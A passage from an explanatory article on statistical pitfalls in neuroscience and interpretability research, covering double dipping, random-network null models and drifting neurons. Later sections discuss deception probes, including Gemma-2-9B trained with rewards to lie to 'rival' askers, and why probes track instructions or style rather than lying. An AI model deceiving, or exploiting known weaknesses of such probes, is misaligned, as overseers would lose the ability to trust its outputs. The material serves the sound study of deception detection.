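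The bias can also affect a comparison that the researcher did not use to select voxels. In a simulation on the website of MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, a region responds equally to conditions A and B but not to C or D. Selecting voxels by the difference between A and D favours voxels where noise happened to raise the response to A. In the same data, A then appears to produce a larger response than B, with p below 0.01. The difference disappears when the region is defined using independent data.

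Physiologists can make the same mistake with single neurons. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a researcher who finds no overall change in firing after a treatment, then groups the neurons by how active they were beforehand. The quiet neurons seem to become more active and the active ones less so. But some neurons were in the quiet group only because of a chance low reading, and their next reading will tend to be higher even if the treatment did nothing.

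Kriegeskorte's group found double dipping in 57 of the 134 brain-scan papers (42 per cent) that five leading journals published in 2008, according to the science journalist Begley in *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer*. Some of the effects reported in those 57 papers may still be real, but they would usually be smaller if measured without double dipping.

### "Voodoo correlations" and the replies

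Edward Vul and colleagues made the most contentious version of this criticism in 2009, in a paper they first circulated as "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience". Studies of emotion and personality were reporting correlations above 0.8 between people's brain activity and their questionnaire scores. Measurement error makes such figures implausible. If repeated scans correlate at 0.7 and repeated questionnaires at 0.8, even a perfect underlying relationship should produce a correlation of only about √(0.7 × 0.8) = 0.75.

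Vul and colleagues surveyed researchers about how they had calculated the correlations in 55 articles. More than half had correlated each voxel's activity with questionnaire scores, then averaged only the voxels whose correlations passed a threshold. In a study of 16 people, a correlation must exceed 0.74 to reach p < 0.001, so every voxel that passes will have a measured correlation above 0.74, even if the true correlation is 0.3.

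Matthew Lieberman and colleagues replied that these studies made only one inference. They said the studies searched the whole brain to test whether a correlation existed, and the number reported afterwards only described the voxels that had passed the test. This is a good defence of the claim that a correlation exists, provided the researchers corrected properly for the number of voxels. It doesn't justify the reported size of the correlation, which Lieberman and colleagues accepted was probably somewhat inflated. The size matters to anyone who wants to know, for example, whether a scan could identify anxious people.

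### Control tasks for probes

Researchers who train a probe on a language model usually test it on separate data, but they can still mistake what the probe has learned for what the model has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this and tried it on ELMo, a language model from 2018. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the model's activity. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from 1 to 45, which stayed the same in every sentence, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels. Since the labels mean nothing, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

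| Probe | Part of speech (% correct) | Random labels (% correct) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 middle units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 middle units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good at parts of speech, but the one with 1,000 middle units can memorise almost anything, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence about the model. The control also affects comparisons between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but the gap between its accuracy on real and random labels was larger on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may do slightly better on the first layer because individual words are easier to recognise there.

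### A p-value from random networks

A control task tests the probe. To test the network, a researcher can run the whole analysis on a copy that has learned nothing, which is the closest equivalent of the dead salmon. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this into a significance test. The researcher makes B copies of the network with random weights, applies the same method to each, and calculates

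p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

The added 1 counts the trained network itself. If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 networks. Even if the trained network beats every random one, p cannot fall below 1/(B + 1). With 20 random networks the minimum is 1/21, or 0.048, and with 100 it is 1/101, or 0.0099.

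Twenty random networks are therefore just enough for one test at the 5 per cent level, but not for several. A researcher who tests 12 layers with a Bonferroni correction needs p to be at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, which requires at least 239 random networks. The researcher could instead compare the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network, which is a single test and so needs fewer networks.

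*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the formula to three linear probes, with 100 random networks for each. Two of the probes use BERT, and the third uses Pythia-160m, a small open model.

| What the probe predicts | Trained network against guessing | Trained network against random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive (BERT) | Every layer much better | No layer significantly better |
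| Parts of speech (BERT) | Better | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of named places (Pythia-160m) | Much better, even before the first layer | Final layers clearly better |

In the third experiment, the random networks kept Pythia's learned embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words at the input), and only the later layers had random weights. The probe explained about 45 per cent of the variance in the coordinates from the embeddings alone, and still about 38 per cent after the embeddings had passed through all the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the gap was about 25 times the standard deviation among the random networks. The difference is therefore practically certain to be real, but not necessarily large, because the random networks all scored nearly the same.

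### What a random network still carries

The random network also contains information about parts of speech, so the table's comparison measures only what training added and doesn't show that most of BERT's layers lack this information. Random weights scramble the input but seldom destroy it. If "awful" and "wonderful" have different codes at the input, they will almost always produce different activity in a random layer, and a probe can learn which activity goes with bad reviews. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* stresses that much of the information about parts of speech is already available in the embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

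BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, even though it failed to beat the random networks. The probes were trained on only 1,000 sentences, and the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers.

The choice of null model decides which question the test answers.

| Null model | What a higher score for the real network suggests |
|---|---|
| Same network, shuffled labels | Its activity is related to the labels |
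| All weights random | Training added something |
| Embeddings kept, later layers random | The later layers added something |
| Copy from partway through training | The rest of training added something |
| Same activity, axes rotated at random | Single units matter, not just the layer as a whole |

Rotating a layer's axes would be a useful test of claims about grandmother units. Rotation keeps all the information in the layer, so a linear probe does about as well as before. If the best "unit" on the rotated axes is as selective as the best real one, the real units are not special. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, similarly argues for testing discoveries about the brain against models that already contain the known facts. He estimates that more than 3,000 studies in his field over a decade may have presented existing knowledge as new because they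 lacked such a test.

Beating a random network is still "a low bar", according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, because several incompatible explanations may clear it. In its example, two units, A and B, each copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher who sets B to 0 finds that the output is still always right and concludes that only A matters. Another researcher sets A to 0 and concludes that only B matters. More data of the same kind won't resolve the disagreement, since both explanations fit perfectly. But setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output, which couldn't happen if only B mattered. The same test on B rules out the explanation that only A matters. The paper recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits until such tests have been run.

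### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a description and then used it to judge which words in other passages activated the feature. Descriptions of features from the random copies scored lower than those from the trained models when the models were small, but about as well when they were larger.

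In a further control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random code for a word each time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. Good scores therefore seem to depend on each word having a consistent code, which a random network preserves. Many features in the random copies responded to a single word or fragment, and such features are easy to describe. One was active for "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Another was active for "Stark" in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark".

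In later layers, the trained models' features had activity spread over a wider range of words than the random models' features, a difference the scores did not capture. Some of these broader features still had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs have found more in a trained model than in a random one, not that they find nothing more.

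In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE. They fixed the SAE's feature directions at random values, held them close to random values, or fixed the weights that determine when each feature is active.

| Test | Fully trained SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
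| Identifying concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The comparison with the version whose directions were held close to random values is weaker evidence against SAEs, because "close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to its starting point, which is far higher than would be expected between random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. But if an SAE restricted in this way does this well on the tests, a good score hardly establishes that an SAE has found the right features.

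Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of SAE they tried explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and almost all of those were the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. An SAE can therefore reconstruct a layer fairly well and still miss most of the rare features.

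### A search for a deception unit

Suppose a researcher searches the 458,752 wide-layer units of Llama 3.1 8B for one that is more active for deceptive statements than for honest ones. At p < 0.001, about 459 units would pass by chance. A Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to about 0.0000001. A looser threshold is reasonable if the researcher only wants leads for later experiments and presents the results that way.

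Researchers should measure the unit's hit rate and false-alarm rate on statements that cover different topics from the statements they used to choose it. Slightly reworded versions of the same lies add little new data, and a unit that responds to the topic rather than to lying will still pass the test.

Finally, they should repeat the search, including the choice of the best unit, on copies of the model with random weights. If the best unit in a random copy separates the statements equally well, the deceptive statements probably differ from the others in their wording. For example, they may contain more denials, so a unit that responds to "never" would look like a deception detector even in an untrained network.

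## Action-value neurons in the striatum: choosing the null hypothesis

In the salmon scan, successive measurements resembled each other, which can make p-values too small. The firing of single neurons also drifts, sometimes over many minutes. This drift causes the most trouble when researchers compare firing with something else that changes slowly, such as what an animal has learned. The best-known dispute over this problem concerns the striatum, where many neuroscientists believed that neurons represent how much reward an animal expects from each available action.

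### Learning the value of a turn

Suppose a rat can turn left or right, and either turn sometimes leads to water. The value of an action is the reward the rat expects from it. In the usual model, Q-learning, the rat updates the value of the turn it has just made and leaves the other value alone:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

The reward is 1 or 0, and α sets how fast the rat learns. If α is 0.1 and the left turn has a value of 0.5, finding water on the left raises the value to 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55. Finding nothing there on the next visit lowers it to 0.55 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.55) = 0.495. The rat's choice depends on the difference between the left value, L, and the right value, R:

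P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(L − R)))

With β at 2.5, values of 0.9 and 0.5 give a 73 per cent chance of turning left.

Researchers can't observe these values, so they find the α and β that best predict the rat's choices, calculate L and R for every trial, and fit each neuron's impulse count as a weighted sum of the two. Dividing a weight by its standard error gives a t-value, and researchers usually call the weight significant if t is above 2 or below −2. If exactly one weight is significant, they classify the cell as an action-value neuron. If both are significant, the cell seems to follow the sum of the values when the weights have the same sign and their difference when the signs are opposite. Studies using such methods classified 10 to 40 per cent of striatal neurons as action-value neurons.

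### Neurons that only drift

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, tested the standard method on simulated neurons. A simulated animal learned by Q-learning in sessions that averaged 174 trials, divided into four blocks with different reward probabilities. The method identified 42 per cent of the 20,000 neurons whose firing followed one of the action values. Another 20,000 neurons were unrelated to the task. Their firing rate began at 2.5 impulses a second and changed on each trial by a random step of about 0.1, for a typical net change of 1.3 over a session. The method also classified 42 per cent of these as action-value neurons, when just under 10 per cent would be expected by chance.

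Suppose the value of turning left is high for 100 trials and low for the next 100, and a drifting neuron averages 6 impulses a trial in the first half and 4 in the second. If the trials were independent and the variance of the impulse counts in each half equaled their mean, the standard error of the difference would be √(6/100 + 4/100) = 0.32, and t would be 2/0.32, or 6.3. But almost any drifting neuron will fire faster or slower in the second half, so its firing will correlate with the value, positively or negatively. The 200 trials contain only one coincidence between a drift and a change in value. Doubling the number of trials in each half would raise t to 8.9 without adding another coincidence. In the simulations, running every block twice did not reduce the false positives.

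Real neurons might drift less than simulated ones. To check, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein paired recordings of real neurons with action values from simulated sessions, which the neurons could not have represented.

| Source of the impulse counts | Classified as action-value neurons |
|---|---|
| Motor cortex of a monkey doing another task (89 neurons) | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats hearing tones (39 neurons) | 23% |
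| Basal ganglia of rats doing a choice task (214 neurons) | 43% |

The basal ganglia are a group of deep structures that includes the striatum. An earlier study had reported action-value neurons in these 214 cells.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed a test now called session permutation. It compares a neuron's t-value for the action values in its own session with its t-values for action values from other sessions. If the neuron's activity only drifts, the t-values should be about as large for the other sessions as for its own. The test reduced the share of simulated drifting neurons misclassified as action-value neurons to about 10 per cent, the level expected by chance, and still detected 29 per cent of the true action-value neurons. They then reanalysed the basal ganglia recordings, this time with values estimated from the rats' choices and a stricter threshold of p < 0.01. The standard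 method classified 32 per cent of the cells as action-value neurons, while session permutation classified 3.6 per cent, and about 2 per cent would be expected by chance. Drift could therefore explain much or all of the original finding, though session permutation is less sensitive than the standard method and may have missed a weak signal.

### Value or choice?

An animal can also learn which way to turn without estimating the reward from either turn. In direct-policy learning, it keeps a single number that sets its probability of turning left. Finding water on the left or nothing on the right raises the number, and the opposite outcomes lower it. Researchers can still fit Q-learning to this animal's choices and calculate values the animal never used.

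Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons that followed this animal's probability of turning left. Such neurons should depend on both calculated values, with opposite signs, but the standard method found this for only 14 per cent. It found exactly one significant weight for another 38 per cent, and so classified them as action-value neurons.

The mistake is to treat a non-significant weight as zero. Suppose a neuron's two t-values have means of 1.5 and −1.5, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. Each then has a 31 per cent chance of passing the threshold. The chance that both pass is 0.31², or 10 per cent, and the chance that exactly one does is 2 × 0.31 × 0.69, or 43 per cent. Adding the animal's choice to the regression hardly helped, as 36 per cent of the simulated choice neurons were still classified as action-value neurons.

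A different experiment could separate the two. Each trial would show one of four colours, in random order, and each colour would have its own reward probabilities.

| Colour | Left | Right | Sum | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | +0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | +0.4 |

Each sum occurs once with each difference, so sum and difference are uncorrelated. A neuron that follows the probability of turning left should depend only on the difference, whereas one that follows the value of the left turn should depend on both. The random order also keeps drift from being mistaken for either. Researchers would have to use the reward probabilities themselves, once the animal has learned them, rather than the estimated values, which still change gradually. In simulations, this design classified 32 per cent of action-value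 neurons, 5 per cent of choice neurons and 0.2 per cent of drifting neurons as action-value neurons.

Even with this design, researchers must decide whether a neuron that follows 0.9L + 0.3R counts as representing the value of turning left. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein acknowledge that no analysis can exclude every alternative. They claim only that no study they found had avoided both problems, not that the striatum lacks action values.

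### The reply from Shin and colleagues

Several laboratories that had reported action-value neurons reanalysed their own recordings. Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, analysed recordings from eight brain areas in 27 rats that had chosen between the arms of a maze. They first tested their methods on simulated neurons that were unrelated to the rats' choices but had a similar correlation from one trial to the next. A sound method should produce 5 per cent false positives.

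| Method | False positives |
|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | Over 10% |
| Shuffling impulse counts within each block | Still above 5% |
| Adding the counts from the previous three trials to the regression | About 5% |
| Session permutation | About 5% |
| Pseudosessions: values from simulated rats under the same rules | About 5% |
| Phase randomisation: artificial impulse counts with the same slow and fast fluctuations, shifted at random | About 5% |

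The last two methods use surrogate data, artificial data that keep some properties of the real data but have no true relationship with the variable of interest. In the real neurons, both methods identified more action-value neurons than chance would produce in every area except the dorsolateral striatum, one of three parts of the striatum tested. Session permutation identified somewhat fewer, but still more than chance would produce in several areas, including the striatum, the orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus.

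Shin and colleagues argue that session permutation may be too strict for their experiment. The better arm always changed sides at the start of a block, and blocks lasted about 40 trials. If two sessions began with the same arm as the better one, their action values rose and fell together, and if they began with different arms, the values were mirror images. A true action-value neuron would therefore also correlate strongly with action values from sessions in which it wasn't recorded, and could fail the test. Pseudosessions have a similar weakness because they follow the same block structure.

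This is a reasonable objection, but the other methods may be too lenient. In the simulated neurons, the underlying firing rate had a correlation of 0.8 from one trial to the next, which fell to 0.8²⁰, or about 0.01, after 20 trials. These neurons therefore hardly drift over a block, which is probably why ordinary regression produced only a little over 10 per cent false positives here, compared with 42 per cent in the earlier simulation. A method that works under mild drift may fail under stronger drift, so the best evidence for value signals comes from the areas that passed session permutation.

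The neurons were also less specialised than the name "action-value neuron" suggests. Among those that responded to an action value, 26 to 63 per cent, depending on the area, also had activity related to the sum of the values, and 13 to 43 per cent to the difference. At most 23 per cent in any area responded to an action value alone. The mixture was similar in monkeys whose task varied the values at random between trials, so drift is unlikely to explain it. Shin and colleagues compare this mixture to the mixed selectivity of prefrontal neurons.

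After this exchange, ordinary regression is no longer acceptable evidence for action-value neurons. The striatum seems to carry some value information that drift can't explain. The 2018 reanalysis does not contradict this, since it used different recordings and a test with limited sensitivity. But few cells seem to represent the value of only one action, and neither study tested whether the animals use these signals to choose.

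### Neurons that follow the price of Bitcoin

The statistician Udny Yule described the problem of drifting signals in 1926, using an apparent correlation between death rates and the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England. He called such results "nonsense correlations". Meijer (2021) gave a modern example in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, comparing the firing of 40,010 neurons in 58 mice with the prices of Bitcoin and Ethereum at the time of each recording.

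| Test | Neurons that pass |
|---|---|
| Ordinary correlation | About 70% |
| Ordinary correlation with Bonferroni correction | About 35% |
| Comparison with shuffled prices | 41.5% |
| Comparison with prices from other dates | 5.6% |
| Comparison with prices from earlier or later in the same session | 4.2% |

The Bonferroni correction accounts for the number of tests but assumes that each p-value is correct. Shuffling fails because it destroys the slow trend in the prices, so the test compares the real prices only with noise. Prices from other dates are a fair comparison because they have trends of their own. When p-values were calculated from that comparison, controlling the false discovery rate left only 0.07 per cent of the neurons significant.

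The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes how this can happen in an ordinary experiment. A stimulus appears mostly on one side, say the left, for about 100 trials, then mostly on the other. If the electrode slips and loses a neuron after the first 100 trials, the neuron will seem to respond more to stimuli on the left.

In *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, Harris (2020) argues that a correlation between two slow signals has to hold across repeats of the whole experiment, so the independent sample is the session, not the trial. He simulated ten drifting neurons over 200 trials, and ordinary regression found a significant relationship with an unrelated variable in all 1,000 simulations. Testing predictions on held-out trials did not prevent these false positives. When he held out trials at random, the neurons seemed to predict the unrelated variable every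 time, because each test trial had close neighbours among the training trials. Holding out continuous stretches of trials still produced false positives in 54 to 92 per cent of simulations.

Harris found that session permutation and pseudosessions worked, but that phase randomisation, which Shin and colleagues prefer for experiments with blocks, produced too many false positives. The firing rates of his simulated neurons drifted to new levels and stayed there, while those of Shin and colleagues soon returned to their average, so the choice of method depends on how real neurons drift. A better solution is to randomise the variable of interest. If the experimenter has drawn the order of the blocks by a known random rule, the same rule can generate thousands of alternative orders to compare with the real one, and this comparison is valid however the firing rates drift.

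### Tokens from the same document

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose a researcher trains a deception probe on 100 documents, half of them deceptive, with 1,000 tokens each. The 100,000 tokens are not independent samples, because tokens from one document share its topic, author and style. Truthfulness also tends to persist from one passage to the next. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) points out that a model can therefore predict text better if it infers early whether the text is reliable and carries that information forward.

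A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of samples as N / (1 + (m − 1)r), where N is the number of tokens, m is the number of tokens per document, and r is the correlation between tokens in the same document. If r is 0.1, the 100,000 tokens are equivalent to about 990 independent ones, and standard errors calculated without this correction are ten times too small.

If the researcher splits the tokens at random into training and test sets, nearly every document will appear in both. The probe can then learn that the document about insurance is deceptive and classify its test tokens correctly. The remedy is to keep each document entirely in one set and to build the null distribution by shuffling labels between whole documents, which preserves the similarities within them. With only six documents, three of them deceptive, there are 20 ways to assign the labels, so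 p can't fall below 0.05 however many tokens the documents contain. Comparing the result with random networks, the null model from the salmon discussion, tests instead whether training added anything.

### A truth probe that followed the prescribed answer

Even with independent documents, a probe may track something that only correlates with truth. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that early truth probes failed on simple negations. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark's explanation that the probes may have identified "other features that correlate with truth on their training data".

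In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which such a feature is easy to see. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

| Who asks | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

If a probe is trained only on allies, its training data come from the first two rows, where the bit and the prescribed answer are identical, so the data can't show which of the two it decodes. Across all four rows, each value of the bit occurs with each answer, as each sum occurs with each difference in the four-colour experiment.

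Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals on every trial tested. He then scored the probes on rival trials by the area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5. The probe trained on allies scored 0.006 at the final layer, so it ranked the trials almost perfectly backwards, as we would expect if it followed the prescribed answer. A researcher who took it for a truth probe might have concluded that the model had stopped representing the truth. But a probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activity.

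The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, which may explain part of its advantage. Because the model always gave the prescribed answer, the results can't show whether the first probe detected the instruction or the model's reply. Since the prompt states the bit, the second probe may just read a copy of it. In a variant, a less consistently deceptive model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe trained on both kinds of trial was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 later, which is evidence against simple copying in that case. None of this shows that the model uses the information, and adding the second probe's direction to the trained Gemma model's activity made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

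Deception probes have similar problems outside this game. Researchers often train them by giving a model the same factual statements after instructing it to pretend to be honest or deceptive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 such probes for *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* and found that the wording of the instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in their performance. On one test of lies under pressure, the standard probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, while one trained with instructions about that kind of dishonesty scored 0.697. They conclude that the probes detect the intent set by the instruction. Earlier probes of this type also flagged fiction and role-play.

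Varying the training data can help. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that probes failed when the style of the text changed, but scored about 0.98 on new styles after training on varied ones. But researchers can vary only the properties they think of. For example, *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probes trained to separate true from false statements confidently label statements that are neither as one or the other.

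Anyone testing a deception probe therefore needs a null distribution that preserves the structure of the documents, and examples in which deception varies independently of the instructions, the topic and the style. The examples are harder to get because, as Jayabahu notes, they have to include labelled cases of deception, and researchers may have none for a model that nobody has yet caught lying.

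## Motion and decision neurons: what stimulation and silencing show

The studies of action-value neurons left open whether rats use those signals to choose. To find out, experimenters have to change the activity and see whether the choices change too. In some of the most careful experiments of this kind, monkeys judge which way a cloud of dots is moving. Two areas of the monkey's brain contain neurons whose firing correlates with these judgements. Silencing the area with the weaker correlation affected the judgements far more than silencing the other.

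### Damaging and stimulating area MT

In the moving-dots task, a monkey watches dots on a screen. A percentage of them, called the coherence, move together in one direction while the rest jump about at random. The monkey then looks at one of two targets to report the direction, and gets a reward if it is right. At zero coherence it can only guess, and at high coherence it rarely makes a mistake.

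Most neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) fire fastest when something moves in their preferred direction. Newsome and Pare (1988), in *A selective impairment of motion perception following lesions*, destroyed part of MT with a chemical and measured the lowest coherence at which monkeys could still judge the direction of motion. This threshold rose several-fold. The monkeys' ability to see faint patterns hardly changed, so a general loss of sight or motivation does not explain the impairment. However, this is only a single dissociation, and the monkeys recovered much of their sensitivity to motion over the following weeks.

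Neighbouring neurons in MT tend to prefer the same direction, so a weak electric current can excite a group that all prefer, say, upward motion. Salzman, Britten and Newsome applied such a current while monkeys watched the dots (*Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction*, 1990), and the monkeys chose the neurons' preferred direction more often. In a larger series (*Microstimulation in visual area MT*, 1992), Salzman, Murasugi and colleagues found a significant effect in 89 of 139 experiments, and in 86 of those 89 the choices shifted towards the preferred direction. The size of the effect varied from site to site, but the current often had about the same effect as raising the coherence by 10 percentage points. Suppose a monkey chooses "up" on half of trials at zero coherence and on 75 per cent of trials at 10 per cent upward coherence. With a current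 of that strength, it would choose "up" on 75 per cent of trials at zero coherence.

These results support the use condition for small groups of MT neurons and nearly meet the error condition. If the dots drift weakly downwards while the current excites "up" neurons, the monkey reports upward motion and misses its reward. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) also found that MT neurons are sensitive enough to account for the monkeys' performance, and concluded that judgements of direction in this task rely heavily on these neurons.

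Stimulation shows what extra activity can do, but not whether the monkey needs the normal activity. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* (2018), Fetsch, Odean and colleagues therefore made small groups of MT neurons sensitive to light, so that a laser could suppress them for a fraction of a second. When the laser cut activity by more than about 45 per cent, choices shifted away from the neurons' preferred direction by the equivalent of 2.1 points of coherence. On some trials the monkeys could decline to judge and take a small guaranteed reward. The laser changed how often they did so, much as a change in the motion would have. That is hard to explain if the neurons merely push the eyes towards one target.

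The effect faded over tens of minutes within each session and was largely absent when the dots stayed on screen for more than 350 milliseconds. An experimenter who used only long displays might have concluded that the monkeys did not need these neurons.

### Silencing the neurons that follow the decision

A neuron in the lateral intraparietal area, or LIP, fires when a monkey is about to look at a particular place. If one of the targets is in that place, the neuron's firing rises while the dots favour that target, and rises faster when coherence is higher. It falls when the dots favour the other target. Many neuroscientists took this as a sign that LIP adds up evidence from MT until there is enough for a decision.

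In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (2016), Katz, Yates and colleagues recorded from both areas and then silenced each one with muscimol, a drug that stops nearby cells from firing. They measured the link between firing and choice with "choice probability". This is the area under the ROC curve for predicting the monkey's choice from one neuron's firing when the stimulus is the same, and it is 0.5 if the firing is unrelated to the choice.

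| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with the area silenced | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

The reported t-value for LIP, 1.4, implies a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the data are compatible with a loss of up to about 9 per cent, but not with a loss close to that seen after silencing MT. The drug did work in LIP, as recordings a millimetre from the injection showed that the cells had stopped firing. Also, when the monkeys were free to look at either of two remembered targets, they chose the one on the affected side less often.

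The neurons that matter more to a decision can have the weaker correlation with choice, as they did here. Suppose a decision depends on the sum of 100 equally noisy, independent neurons. Each neuron's firing then correlates with the sum at only 1/√100 = 0.1. A later neuron that copies the sum correlates with it perfectly, even if nothing depends on the copy. Real MT neurons share some of their noise, which changes the figures, but we still can't tell from the correlation which neuron contributes to the decision and which only follows it.

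Ten years earlier, Hanks (2006) had reported that stimulating LIP affected what monkeys chose and how quickly. Katz and colleagues replied that the current may have spread along nerve fibres to other areas. They also accepted that LIP may contribute to the decision alongside areas that can make it without LIP.

### A deficit that disappears within a session

In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (2022), Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues suspected that other parts of the brain had taken over before the earlier experiments could detect a loss. They silenced a volume of LIP about 1.5 times as large as in those experiments, in one half of the brain, and examined the monkeys' choices in order instead of averaging over whole sessions. Two monkeys judged moving dots, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first.

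Each half of the brain mainly handles the opposite side of space. In the first 100 trials after the first injection, all four monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the silenced area less often than before. In sessions with a clear bias, the monkeys were right on about 60 per cent of the early trials when that target was correct, and on 80 to 100 per cent when the other target was correct. The bias had almost disappeared after about 500 trials, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias was also weaker in later sessions.

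Averaging can hide such an effect. Suppose silencing lowers the monkey's accuracy by 20 percentage points at first, and the deficit shrinks steadily to zero over 500 trials. In a session of 1,500 trials, the average deficit is 20 × ½ × ⅓, or about 3 points.

Compensation may not fully explain why Katz and colleagues found no effect, because they looked for changes within and between sessions and found none. Jeurissen and colleagues suggest that Katz and colleagues' injections missed too many of the relevant neurons, and that the movement in their display was so conspicuous that the monkeys did not need to add up evidence over time. Katz and colleagues also found no effect with the usual dots, which counts against only the second suggestion.

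The new result also does not show that LIP adds up evidence. Silencing LIP mainly made the monkeys avoid one side, and it affected their sensitivity inconsistently. A monkey would behave the same way if the target on that side merely seemed less worth choosing. Jeurissen and colleagues point out that LIP in the other hemisphere was intact and carries evidence for both targets, so it could have preserved sensitivity. An experiment that silenced LIP in both hemispheres and examined the first hundred trials would be more informative.

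### Why a sudden loss can do more harm than a permanent one

Compensation makes an area look less important than it normally is. Silencing can also make an area look more important than it is. In 2015, Timothy Otchy and colleagues found that suddenly silencing a region called Nif in zebra finches badly disrupted the birds' learned songs. Destroying the region also disrupted the songs at first, but they recovered within about two days. The team found a similar contrast in rats, where temporarily silencing motor cortex disrupted a learned movement that could survive permanent damage to it.

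In the finches, they traced the problem to HVC, another song region, which receives signals from Nif. Losing those signals disturbed HVC's activity, which returned to normal over the same two days as the song. They proposed that neurons adjust their excitability to keep their average activity steady. In a toy example of how this could work, an HVC neuron gets a steady input of 6 from Nif and an extra 5 from elsewhere whenever a note is due, and it fires if the total exceeds its threshold.

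| | Input when a note is due | Input at other times | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nif intact | 11 | 6 | 10 | Fires on time |
| Just after losing Nif | 5 | 0 | 10 | Never fires |
| Two days later | 5 | 0 | 4 | Fires on time |

In this example, silencing Nif stops the song even though the timing information never came from Nif. The effect is "off-target" because the damage to behaviour arises in a region other than the one the experimenter silenced.

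To interpret such experiments, it helps to distinguish three kinds of cause:

- Activity is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour cannot occur without it.
- Activity is sufficient for an effect if producing the activity brings about the effect.
- Activity is permissive if the behaviour requires a certain level of it, but changes above that level do not determine what the animal does.

A radio needs power to play any station, but the power supply doesn't select the station. Nif has a similar permissive role in the toy example until the threshold adjusts, after which it is no longer necessary.

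Necessity and sufficiency also depend on the circumstances. Stimulating MT is sufficient to bias the choice of a monkey that is already watching dots and knows the task. If two groups of neurons carry the same signal and either is enough, neither is necessary, although both may normally contribute. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) claims that face-selective units in an artificial network are both necessary and sufficient for face perception. Activating them biased the network's answers towards faces, and suppressing them impaired its face recognition. The impairment shows that the network normally depends on these units, but they are strictly necessary only if it can't recognise faces without them.

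### Deleting selective units

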